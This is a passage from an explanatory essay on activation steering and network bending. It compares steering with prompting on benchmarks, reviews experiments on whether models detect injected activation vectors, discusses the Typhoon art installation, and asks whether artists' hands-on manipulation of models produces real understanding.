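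The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero, so a model that talks only about bridges scores zero. For each steering method and concept, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and the other half to measure the score.

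| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (first 20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Difference in means works like the wedding method but uses averages. It takes the average activation over 72 texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over 72 texts that don't. It did far worse than a prompt, and steering with single features, as in Golden Gate Claude, did worse still. Prompting was also the only method in the table that improved much with the larger model. With every steering method, the model followed the instruction less closely as the steering strength increased.

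Wu and colleagues count LoReFT, the runner-up, as fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small insert that alters the activations. This makes it an intervention too, closer to the trained inserts for butterfly pictures than to a fixed vector. The table therefore doesn't cleanly separate changes to weights from changes to activations. Training doesn't guarantee a high score either, since a plain steering vector trained on the same texts averaged 0.03, the lowest in the comparison.

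AxBench also tested how well each method recognises a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Difference in means scored 0.94, slightly better than asking a language model. The autoencoder features scored 0.70. Picking the feature that best recognised each concept raised this to 0.92 but lowered the average steering score from 0.165 to 0.157, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept may be poor for producing it.

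The poor result came partly from the features' automatic labels, many of which describe single words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and got close to AxBench's result for LoRA. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right, since LoRA scored lower than prompting, and much lower on the larger model.

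Prompting is a better way than steering to get a model to mention a bridge. The case for steering is stronger when words give poor control, such as when a user wants a little more or less of something that is hard to put into an instruction.

### Asking the model whether it noticed

Golden Gate Claude described itself as a bridge because the clamped feature pushed its answers toward the bridge. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a model can report that someone has tampered with its activations. Later experiments build on one by Jack Lindsey, who also worked on *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

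The experimenter makes a vector for a concept, usually by subtracting the model's activations on neutral prompts from its activations on prompts about the concept. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) scales each vector to length 1, so that the coefficient multiplying it alone sets the strength. The experimenter adds the vector to the model's activations while the model processes a conversation, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Runs without an injection serve as controls.

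*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open-weight models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms in the control runs. The result held across prompts and dialogue formats. The ability appeared only in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Training on preferences between pairs of answers could produce it, but fine-tuning on example answers did not.

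A vector for cats makes a model write about cats whether or not the model has detected the injection, so naming the concept while the injection is still running is weak evidence of detection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by switching the vector off before the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writes anything. The injection can then affect the output only through the stored keys and values from the altered part of the conversation, much as old frames lingered in LongLive's cache. The paper reports that the model could still detect the earlier injection.

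A harder objection is that the injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by also asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" during the injection. If the score of "yes" minus "no" rises from −5 to −1 on the question about injected thoughts, and from −6 to −2 on the question about breathing, the first rise is not evidence of detection. Across eight layers and five injection strengths, the general shift towards "yes" explained all of the apparent detection.

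A false-alarm rate of zero does not by itself rule out that the injection simply pushes the model towards answering "yes", because the control runs contain no injection. The convincing control is to ask the model an unrelated yes-or-no question under the same injection. However, a failure in a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't show that larger models fail for the same reason.

Detection rates also depend on how experimenters count answers, because strong injections often garble the output. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tried 821 concepts at many settings, in 61,575 trials on a Qwen model and 26,272 on a Llama model. It calculated detection rates only from replies that were coherent or that denied any introspection. If 60 of 100 replies are unusable and 20 of the other 40 report an injection, this method gives a rate of 50 percent, although only 20 percent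 of all trials produced a usable detection. Excluding garbled replies is reasonable, since they give no evidence about introspection, but the resulting rate describes only the trials with usable replies.

That study also sorted the "yes" answers by whether they named the right concept, a wrong one or none. It concluded that the models detect that something has happened without identifying what. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* proposes a circuit that would fit this. In it, some features soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions, and respond more strongly to larger ones. They suppress other features that normally make the model answer "no".

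Such a circuit only detects unusual activations, which is still surprising in a language model but more modest than access to its own thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that models can sometimes identify the concept, so the two papers differ on how much a model can tell about what was injected. Injecting random vectors of the same size would help settle this. If a model reports those as often as concept vectors, it is detecting the disturbance rather than the concept.

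### Steering towards more creative text

Steering seems a natural way to make a model more creative, because "be more creative" is a vague instruction. In *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity* (2024), researchers took a collection of creative writing prompts and had GPT-4o write a dull version of each. The difference between the steered model's average activations on the two sets gave them a direction they could add to make a text more creative, or use to score how creative a text was. They warn that this direction reflects creative writing and its usual subjects, not creativity in general.

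The results of *CreativityNeuro* (2026) support that warning. The paper compares activation steering with its own method, which changes a model's weights. When models had to list words as unrelated to each other as possible, steering averaged 93.9 and the weight changes 94.1. But steering did not carry over reliably to open-ended tasks judged by human raters, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. The weight changes did, with small to moderate gains in originality in all six models, and the gain was statistically significant in four. The paper also cites earlier work in which personas and public figures were harder to steer towards than simpler behaviours, which is discouraging for a novelist who wants to adjust how strongly a model takes on a character.

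Making a model more inventive might also make it more prone to mistakes. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) built a creativity vector from 50 pairs of story prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asked for a story that used the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" but wasn't about filling up a car, and the second asked for a straightforward story with the same words. The researchers added and subtracted the vector while the model answered trivia questions, to see whether its accuracy changed. They concluded that creativity and hallucination have a common basis.

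### A storm on the Beaufort scale

Artists have documented far less work of this kind with text than with images and sound. One exception is *Typhoon*, an installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a hurricane, which was documented with more measurements than most of the bent images. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, starts from Conrad's first paragraph and then continues from its own output indefinitely (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026, *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*). A cloned voice reads the text aloud over sounds of wind and water. As the storm rises, lines of text fill the screen and the background turns from navy blue to crimson.

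The project's literary artist rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). The team computed the steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations on the 117 stormiest passages from its average activations on the 74 calmest. Adding this vector makes the text calmer, and subtracting it makes the text stormier. The team also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a passage's storm rating from the model's activations.

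They tried 224 combinations of layer and strength. The middle layers gave the most control, but strong settings there also did the most damage to the prose. Steering from calm into a storm was easier than steering out of one. They kept eight settings that were reasonably coherent and spread over the scale.

They then compared four ways of following the novella's rise and fall. Prompting described the required wind force and prose style at every step. Static steering used the one setting closest to the target. Adaptive steering, which the installation uses, wrote a passage with each of the eight settings and kept the one whose probe score was closest to the target. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the passages rise and fall in exactly the planned order. A language model judged which passages were degenerate, meaning that they had left the story, become incoherent or started to sound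 like a chatbot.

| Method | Correlation with the planned arc | Degenerate passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| No steering | – | 50% |
| Prompting | 0.36 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 58% |

This reverses AxBench's ranking. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.96 is biased in favor of adaptive steering, because the same probe selected and scored the passages. So the artist rated 182 shuffled passages without knowing their targets. These ratings correlated with the planned force at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting.

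Adaptive steering also had eight attempts at each passage, compared with one for prompting. Static steering had one attempt too and still followed the arc much better than prompting, so choosing among attempts doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the team had searched hundreds of steering settings, and there is no sign of a similar search for good prompts. A larger model would probably also follow the written descriptions better, as Gemma did in AxBench. A fairer test would give prompting eight attempts and the same probe.

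The installation still needs a prompt to keep its text set on the ship. With the full instructions, 96 percent of character mentions were of Conrad's captain, chief mate or chief engineer. When the team removed the instructions about cast, setting and style, this fell to 28 percent, and the most common other character was Marlow, who narrates other books by Conrad. The prompt and the opening paragraph supply the characters and setting, while steering supplies the weather. Nobody measured how much the result reads like Conrad.

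More than half of the steered passages were degenerate. Some repeated "sailors" over and over, and one moved the story to a planet with two moons. Chatbot phrases, including an offer of further help in the middle of the narrative, appeared almost only under steering. The artists made these failures part of the piece. A different synthetic voice reads the degenerate passages, and words that come from the model rather than from Conrad jump out of the scrolling text.

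The team also tried to reduce the number of degenerate passages. Because the model continues from its own output, one bad passage leads to others: 82 percent of continuations were clean after ten clean passages, but only 28 percent after ten degenerate ones. The team added a second probe to reject degenerate candidates before the storm probe was used to choose among the rest. In runs where the model could see its last 100 passages, this cut the number of degenerate passages to between a third and a half of what it had been. But the correlation with the planned arc fell from 0.96 to 0.79, because the storm probe had scored some passages that strayed from the subject as calm weather, and rejecting them left few calm passages to choose from.

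## Whether hands-on manipulation explains a model

People who build bending tools often claim that altering a model teaches artists how it works. Cole and colleagues, for example, write that their real-time video tool gives a "near-mechanistic feel" for what particular layers and neurons do. Such claims could mean that artists learn to predict a change's effect, to name the mechanism that causes it, or to work with a practised feel for the model, as a potter has for clay.

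In the small network from the start, a person can have one of these abilities without another. Suppose someone removes h2 at x = 1, 2 and 3 and sees the output fall by 2, 1 and 0. The rule "the output falls by 3 − x" predicts all three results, but it also predicts that removing h2 at x = 4 will raise the output by 1. The output actually stays the same, because h2 is ReLU(−x + 3) and can't go below zero. Someone who knew this mechanism would have predicted no change. Another person might know neither the rule nor the mechanism but have played with the network long enough to get any output they want in two or three tries.

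### What the artists claim

Explainable AI for the Arts (XAIxArts), a research community that judges explanations by what they let artists do, began as a workshop series in 2023. At the 2024 workshop, 39 researchers and artists developed the themes of a manifesto. In *XAIxArts Manifesto*, Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that most explanations of AI serve engineering or productivity. They call for first-person accounts of working with AI, artists' residencies in AI laboratories, and hackathons. Their four themes are fairness and inclusion, the value of artistic practice, hacking and glitches, and openness. They write that by embracing glitches "we will reveal AI's underlying mechanisms". This is a claim about how AI works, not only about how working with it feels, and they offer no evidence for it, which is normal in a manifesto.

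Abuzuraiq and Pasquier base their argument on reflection-in-action, an idea from Donald Schön's 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*. Schön argued that skilled people think while they work. They try something, notice how the material responds and adjust the next attempt. Artists have long got to know brushes and cameras this way. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier worry that online collections of thousands of ready-made image models discourage it, because users move on to the next model before they know the last one. They expect their ComfyUI plugin to foster both behavioural understanding (how inputs lead to outputs) and theoretical understanding (what the components do). Someone who only writes prompts can also learn how inputs lead to outputs, so the case for bending has to depend on knowledge of the components or a feel for the model.

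In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson call their goal "material intimacy", a hands-on relationship with a model's internal states that users can't get through a prompt box. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (2026) applies a similar idea to sound, where designers get to know a neural audio model by repeatedly exploring it and configuring it for an instrument.

Broad argues that the finished works can also explain AI to viewers. In the thesis, Broad writes that the flawless realism of generated media makes it easy to forget the computation behind it. Visible interventions remind viewers of that computation, as glitch art did for digital media.

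### An artwork about an endless search

Broad (2026), in *Still searching for an (un)stable equilibrium*, describes new videos meant to give an understanding of AI "grounded in sensation rather than in demonstration". They involve an altered training procedure, not network bending, but they are a good test of whether an artwork can explain a mechanism. Each video shows the pictures a generator makes from the same random numbers at every step of its training. No training data are involved. The generator learns only from a discriminator whose weights are random and never change, and its goal is to maximise the average of

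log(1 − log D(G(z)))

Here G(z) is the picture made from the random numbers z, and D is the discriminator's output for that picture. Broad explains that training moves towards the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, so training can never finish.

The printed formula doesn't support that explanation if D is a probability between 0 and 1, as it usually is in this notation. The logarithm of D is then never positive, so the outer logarithm never receives a number below 1. The objective is 0.53 when D is 0.5, 1.72 when D is 0.01 and 2.32 when D is 0.0001. It is always defined but has no maximum, which would also give training no end point. (The program may use raw scores instead of probabilities, in which case Broad's account could be closer to the truth.)

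A viewer can't tell from the video which account is right, because pictures that never settle would fit both. The video may well make people curious about how training works, but viewers need the accompanying text to learn why the pictures don't settle. Broad likewise calls the description of the work a narrative that guides the viewer.

### Reading a mechanism from a glitch

Makers, unlike viewers, can try things and see what happens. After their sweep, Cole and Grierson could predict how shifting or flipping the attention maps would affect a scene. This is useful, but they had not found the mechanism, and their explanation of why the horse stayed upright was unconvincing. Interpretability researchers make similar mistakes with activation patching, although they have developed controls that catch some of these mistakes.

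Cole and Grierson also treat whatever survives an intervention as revealing the model's assumptions. In the Hollywood kiss, the pose and the signs of gender survived blurring, which they take as evidence that the model falls back on conventional figures. They might be right, but a blur removes fine detail before coarse shapes such as a pose. To test this, they could blur an unusual embrace in the same way. If its pose survived equally well, the original result would reflect the blur rather than the model's conventions.

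An artist can learn a real mechanism that plays no part in the model's normal operation, such as the dormant unit added to the small network earlier. Someone who repeatedly activated that unit by multiplying h1 by 5 could learn to predict its effect perfectly without learning anything about how the network handles ordinary inputs. This is fine for making art, but misleading if the artist presents the result as how the model usually works.

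### Feeling that one understands

Most of the evidence that bending teaches people about models comes from the people who made the tools. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier report no user study, and Cole and colleagues leave one to future work. Cole and Grierson defend their approach as autobiographical design, in which designers study their own long-term use of a system because some problems appear only with repeated use. They acknowledge that their findings come from their own practice with one model and may not hold for others. Autobiographical design is a good way to find hypotheses, but it can't show whether other people would learn the same things, or whether the makers understand as much as they think they do.

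That feeling can be unreliable. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people how a program classified sentences as positive or negative. The participants then predicted its decisions on new sentences and rated how predictable they found it. The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Adding randomness to the program made their predictions less accurate but did not lower their ratings. Letting participants try the program on their own inputs had no significant effect on accuracy, though about a fifth of those who could do so never did.

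After Schuff and colleagues controlled for trust and several other factors, participants who found the program more predictable did predict it somewhat better. To explain the mismatch between how well people felt they understood the program and how well they predicted it, they suggest the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands something better than one does. Participants may have relied on their own reading of each sentence and mistaken this for knowledge of the program. An artist watching a horse deform could similarly mistake knowledge of horses for knowledge of the model. But the participants were crowdworkers trying out a text classifier, not artists with months of practice at changing activations. The study is a reason to test artists' predictions, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong.

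### Judging the knowledge by its use

Artists can reply that prediction and mechanism are the wrong standards for judging an explanation. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier hold that explainability is valuable insofar as it helps artists get the results they want. A potter can glaze a bowl well without knowing the chemistry. Artists may not even want accurate predictions. Broad, for example, was most strongly drawn to experiments when unable to predict their results.

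This defence of practical knowledge is reasonable, but it gives up the manifesto's claim about mechanisms. It can also be tested. If practice produces skill, an experienced artist should reach a desired result in fewer attempts than a beginner and be able to reach it again a week later.

The most relevant user study, *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), asked eight machine-learning practitioners (engineers and researchers, not artists) to correct errors made by CLIP. In one task, words written over a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. The participants first saw which internal features had contributed to each answer, then got sliders that could remove a feature, double it or set it anywhere in between.

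All eight participants corrected both errors, in an average of 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. One fixed the first error on the fourth attempt without ever recognising what was wrong. Only one understood that the slider multiplied an activation. Four thought it adjusted weights, and another thought it fine-tuned the model. People can therefore get the result they want from an intervention while misunderstanding what they are changing.

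Both errors were easy to spot, and because everyone succeeded, the study can't show how much the sliders helped. All participants did the two tasks in the same order, so practice, an easier problem, or both could explain why they made fewer attempts on the second. Six participants said what they thought was causing an error before they moved a slider, which comes close to a prediction test, but Labarta and colleagues did not score their predictions.

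Other recent studies measured different things:

- *DimSteer* (2026) had 16 people revise text with steering sliders and by prompting the same model, and compared effort, control and preference.
- *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) tested whether steering brought a chatbot's answers closer to what users preferred.
- *DeformTune* (2025) gave 11 students without formal musical training a soft controller for four dimensions of a music model, to find out what they needed explained.
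- *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) found no significant difference in how well people said they understood an image-recognition model when its explanations were interactive. Six participants did correct a misreading by editing the picture and watching the explanation change.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants could directly change the internal values of a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates concepts that people can name and then bases its decision on them. Participants' own classifications were not significantly more accurate when they had changed these values. The estimated effect was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, and people may have used the controls more on difficult cases.

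### The missing study

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which artists predict an intervention's effect before and after using a bending tool, but the methods for one already exist. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses both forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, in which people look for a change that gives a different output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people's predictions before and after they see a model's explanation of its answer.

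In a suitable experiment, researchers could randomly divide 90 working artists who are new to bending into three groups. One group would bend an image model for ten hours over two weeks. Another would watch recordings of those sessions. The third would read two pages on what is known about the model's layers and denoising steps, and spend the remaining time writing prompts.

Everyone would take a 40-question test before and after. For each question, they would see an unaltered picture and a setting, such as a 45-degree rotation in a particular layer, and choose which of four altered pictures resulted. The wrong answers would come from other settings applied to the same picture, so guessing would get about 10 right. The final test would use new prompts and seeds, so remembering particular pictures wouldn't help. Participants would also rate their confidence, to reveal any false sense of understanding.

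Suppose all groups start at 10, and the benders finish at 22, the watchers at 21 and the readers at 14. People would then have learned a lot from seeing many examples, but almost nothing more from controlling the model themselves. A large gap between benders and watchers would be much better evidence for material intimacy than anything published so far.

To test practical feel, the experimenters could give participants a target picture, count how many attempts they need to get close to it, and repeat the task a week later. Artists could choose some of the targets, which would answer the objection that the test ignores their goals. Testing knowledge of mechanisms is harder, because people can pick up the right terms without understanding them. The experimenters could ask participants to predict a result on which rival explanations differ, such as what happens to a video when only its self-attention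 maps are flipped.

### What researchers and artists have taken from each other

Artists have borrowed much from technical research. *Typhoon* uses steering vectors and probes, and the trained inserts for butterfly pictures depend on CLIP. According to Broad, the musician Nao Tokui built an interface that applies network bending to a StyleGAN model trained on spectrograms and loops the sound for live performance. *Seizing the Means of Production* (2024) traces DeepDream, an early method for visualising a network's activations, to the same kind of inquiry into how AI works internally.

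StyleGAN3 is the clearest example of borrowing in the other direction, since its developers cite the network bending paper. It is uncertain how much the paper influenced their design, but Broad notes that they also released an interface that lets users shift and rotate the generator's internal maps. IRCAM's TorchBend also drew on circuit bending.

In these cases, researchers adopted a method of manipulating networks. There seems to be no documented case of researchers taking a claim about a mechanism from an artwork and confirming it. A study of layers and neurons planned by Cole and colleagues may provide one.
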